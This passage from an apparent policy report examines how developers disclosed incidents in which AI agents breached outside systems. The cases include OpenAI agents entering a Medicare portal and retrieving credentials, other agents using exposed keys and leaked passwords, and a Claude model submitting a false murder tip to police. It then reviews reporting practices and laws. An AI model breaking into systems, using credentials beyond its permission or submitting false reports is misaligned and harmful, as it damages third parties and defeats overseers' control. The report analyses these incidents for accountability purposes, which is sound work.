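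| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach |

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face attack, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It then waited about 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. The widely quoted delay of 84 days counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, so the actual time was closer to 83 days.

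Services Australia also lost time. The portal stayed online with the flaw for more than five and a half days after OpenAI reported it by email. The email called the flaw a "security vulnerability" and went to an address that receives many reports of possible weaknesses, so staff first spent days checking whether it was real. A notice headed "our agent entered your server on 19 June", also sent to the government's national cyber security centre, would probably have got a faster response.

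The email also wrongly stated that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated the error. OpenAI's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The error is significant because an agency that believes nobody has taken its passwords has less reason to change them. According to both the email and OpenAI's later statement, the model did not access individual patients' records.

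OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, covers three bodies besides Medicare. The model retrieved configuration data and logs from a New South Wales crime-mapping site, and agents used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria. Agents got only material that appears to have been public from the health and welfare institute.

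On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records going back to November 2025.

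### Where the other delays arose

A notification delay has two parts: the time a company takes to discover what its agent did and the time it then takes to tell the affected party.

| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, OpenAI | 54 days | 30 days | 84 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, Anthropic | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |
| Earliest of three breaches in tests, Anthropic | About three months | About 3 days | About three months |

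In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it submitted a form on the police department's page about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone near the scene. Its instructions banned logins, purchases and personal data but did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department had already identified the tip as spam and found no unauthorised access to its systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The department still called the delay "unacceptable".

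The day before that notice, Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company would notify Australian authorities of misaligned activity "within a matter of days, or sooner". The nine days in the Philadelphia case roughly fit "within a matter of days".

TechRadar lists a four-month delay for Google, measured from its Gemini model's breaches in May to the company's confirmation. The three affected companies may have learned of the breaches at a different time. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, as quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and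 need for more transparency*.

A legal deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the delay after discovery. A three-day limit would have reduced the total delay in the Medicare case from 84 days to 57, but in the Philadelphia case only from 81 to 75. Developers can reduce the time before discovery only by examining their records sooner.

Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warn against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The Medicare case weakens that argument for the first notice, since OpenAI waited a month and still got the credentials wrong. A short warning followed by corrections would have let the agency close the portal in August. The slides also warn against treating a reporting rule as a substitute for the ability to respond, and Services Australia's slow handling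 of the email supports that concern.

### Key practices 8 to 10

The last three of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover reporting. Under practice 8, an organisation notifies everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including intermediate targets. It also shares timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' responders, and lessons with other developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers. Including intermediate targets matters because agents often use other people's services to reach their final target. After the July attack, OpenAI contacted the owners of text-sharing sites, screenshot services and other web tools that its agents had used, according to HRD's *OpenAI discloses more victims in rogue agent cyber incident*.

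Under Practice 9, which covers reporting to government, organisations first meet their legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They may then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to AI centres at NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a normal breach report may describe only the damaged system. Practice 10 recommends telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA.

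The co-founder of a security vendor argues in TechRadar that this guidance neglects victims. About half of the disclosed incidents he counted reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time, but the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents.

Two of the practices could still help victims. Under practice 8, developers should notify them, and practice 2 recommends a channel through which outsiders can report an incident to the developer. If the router manufacturer knew whose model was behind the login, it could use that channel to get the agent stopped. But the guidance gives the manufacturer no right to be notified, sets no deadline and doesn't cover how the manufacturer should respond. The manufacturer can follow ordinary incident response guidance, since from its side the event is an intrusion. The co-founder also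 suggests reporting the intrusion to the authorities and making sure developers can find the right contact.

### What the law requires

Several laws set reporting deadlines, but they bind different organisations and have different triggers. The last column shows how each law applies to the router manufacturer case, assuming that everyone involved operates in that law's jurisdiction.

| Law | Who has the duty | Trigger | Deadline or period | Router manufacturer case |
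|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Providing or using such a system | Keep logs for at least six months | Does not apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Does not apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | Might apply to the developer |
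| EU NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | A significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | Might apply to the manufacturer |
| US CIRCIA | Covered critical infrastructure organisations, once the final rule is in effect | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | Might apply to the manufacturer |
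| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Probably does not apply |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Probably does not apply |
| Illinois Personal Information Protection Act | Organisations holding residents' personal information | A breach of that information | Without unreasonable delay | Applies only if the files contain such information |

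Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers respectively to keep the logs they control. Article 26 also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as safety components in water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). In practice, Article 73 also applies from those dates, because it covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk.

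Even after those dates, the utility agent would probably not count as high-risk, because it maintains an office network. An agent that set the flow at a pumping station might count as high-risk if its failure could endanger people or property.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025 to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act defines a serious incident as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Copying a few configuration files does not fit any of these well. But the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models requires developers who sign it to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, so they might have to report the intrusion. The Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model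 reaches the market, which makes cases like OpenAI's internal tests harder to classify.

NIS2, which each member state applies through its own law, comes closest to covering the case. Its sectors include makers of computer and electronic products, and an incident can be significant without an outage if it could cause considerable damage to others. Customers' router settings may show an attacker how to enter their networks, so the manufacturer would have a strong reason to report. However, the 24-hour reporting deadline starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident, and it may take months to notice that an attacker used a valid login.

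The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires no reports until CISA's final rule takes effect. In May 2026, the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions still described the deadlines as proposed, so operators need to check the rule's current status. Under the proposal, operators would have to report a substantial loss of confidentiality even if it disrupted nothing, as well as unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider or other supplier.

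The California and New York laws address much larger dangers. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's amended law largely follows these definitions. Neither law requires a deployer such as the utility to report incidents.

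The Illinois act in the table is a general data breach law. Illinois legislators considered bills on frontier models in 2026, so developers should check whether the state has added its own duty.

None of these laws plainly requires the utility or the developer to tell the manufacturer. Most reports go to an authority, which might pass the information on but might not know who else needs it. An organisation could therefore comply with every law in the table and still leave the victim uninformed. For now, telling the victim has to depend on contracts and voluntary notices.

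A US Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. Another bill, from Senator Edward Markey, would create a five-member board to investigate major cyber and AI incidents, ExecutiveGov reports. The board would not act as a regulator.

### Who answers for the harm

Reporting duties do not determine who pays or faces punishment. If the router manufacturer sued, an indemnity clause could settle how the utility and the developer split the cost, but it could not remove the manufacturer's claim. The lawyers in the National Law Review expect the October practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, even though the practices are voluntary. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

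Companies in Australia currently decide for themselves whether to report such breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to the inquiry, and both said they would welcome a legal duty to report. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare case. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory reporting and a regulator that could impose significant penalties, in a bill planned for 2027.

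The recommendations are more tentative than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes them as calling on the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" and to explore legal protection for those who disclose incidents and near-misses. Legal protection could encourage a developer to send a notice before it is sure of the facts. But if the protection also covered late or misleading notices, developers would face much less pressure to report promptly and accurately.

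Another recommendation is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by a model it developed. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it broke no existing law. Federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

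The proposed offence fits the Medicare case, where OpenAI built the model, ran it and chose its safeguards. Responsibility is harder to assign at the utility, because the developer trained a model that would use a leaked password, the utility let it reach the internet, and the manufacturer left the password valid. As described, the offence would cover only the developer. Kwon, whose company's agent had broken in, told the inquiry that Australian organisations should also invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sensible, but the company has an interest in giving it.
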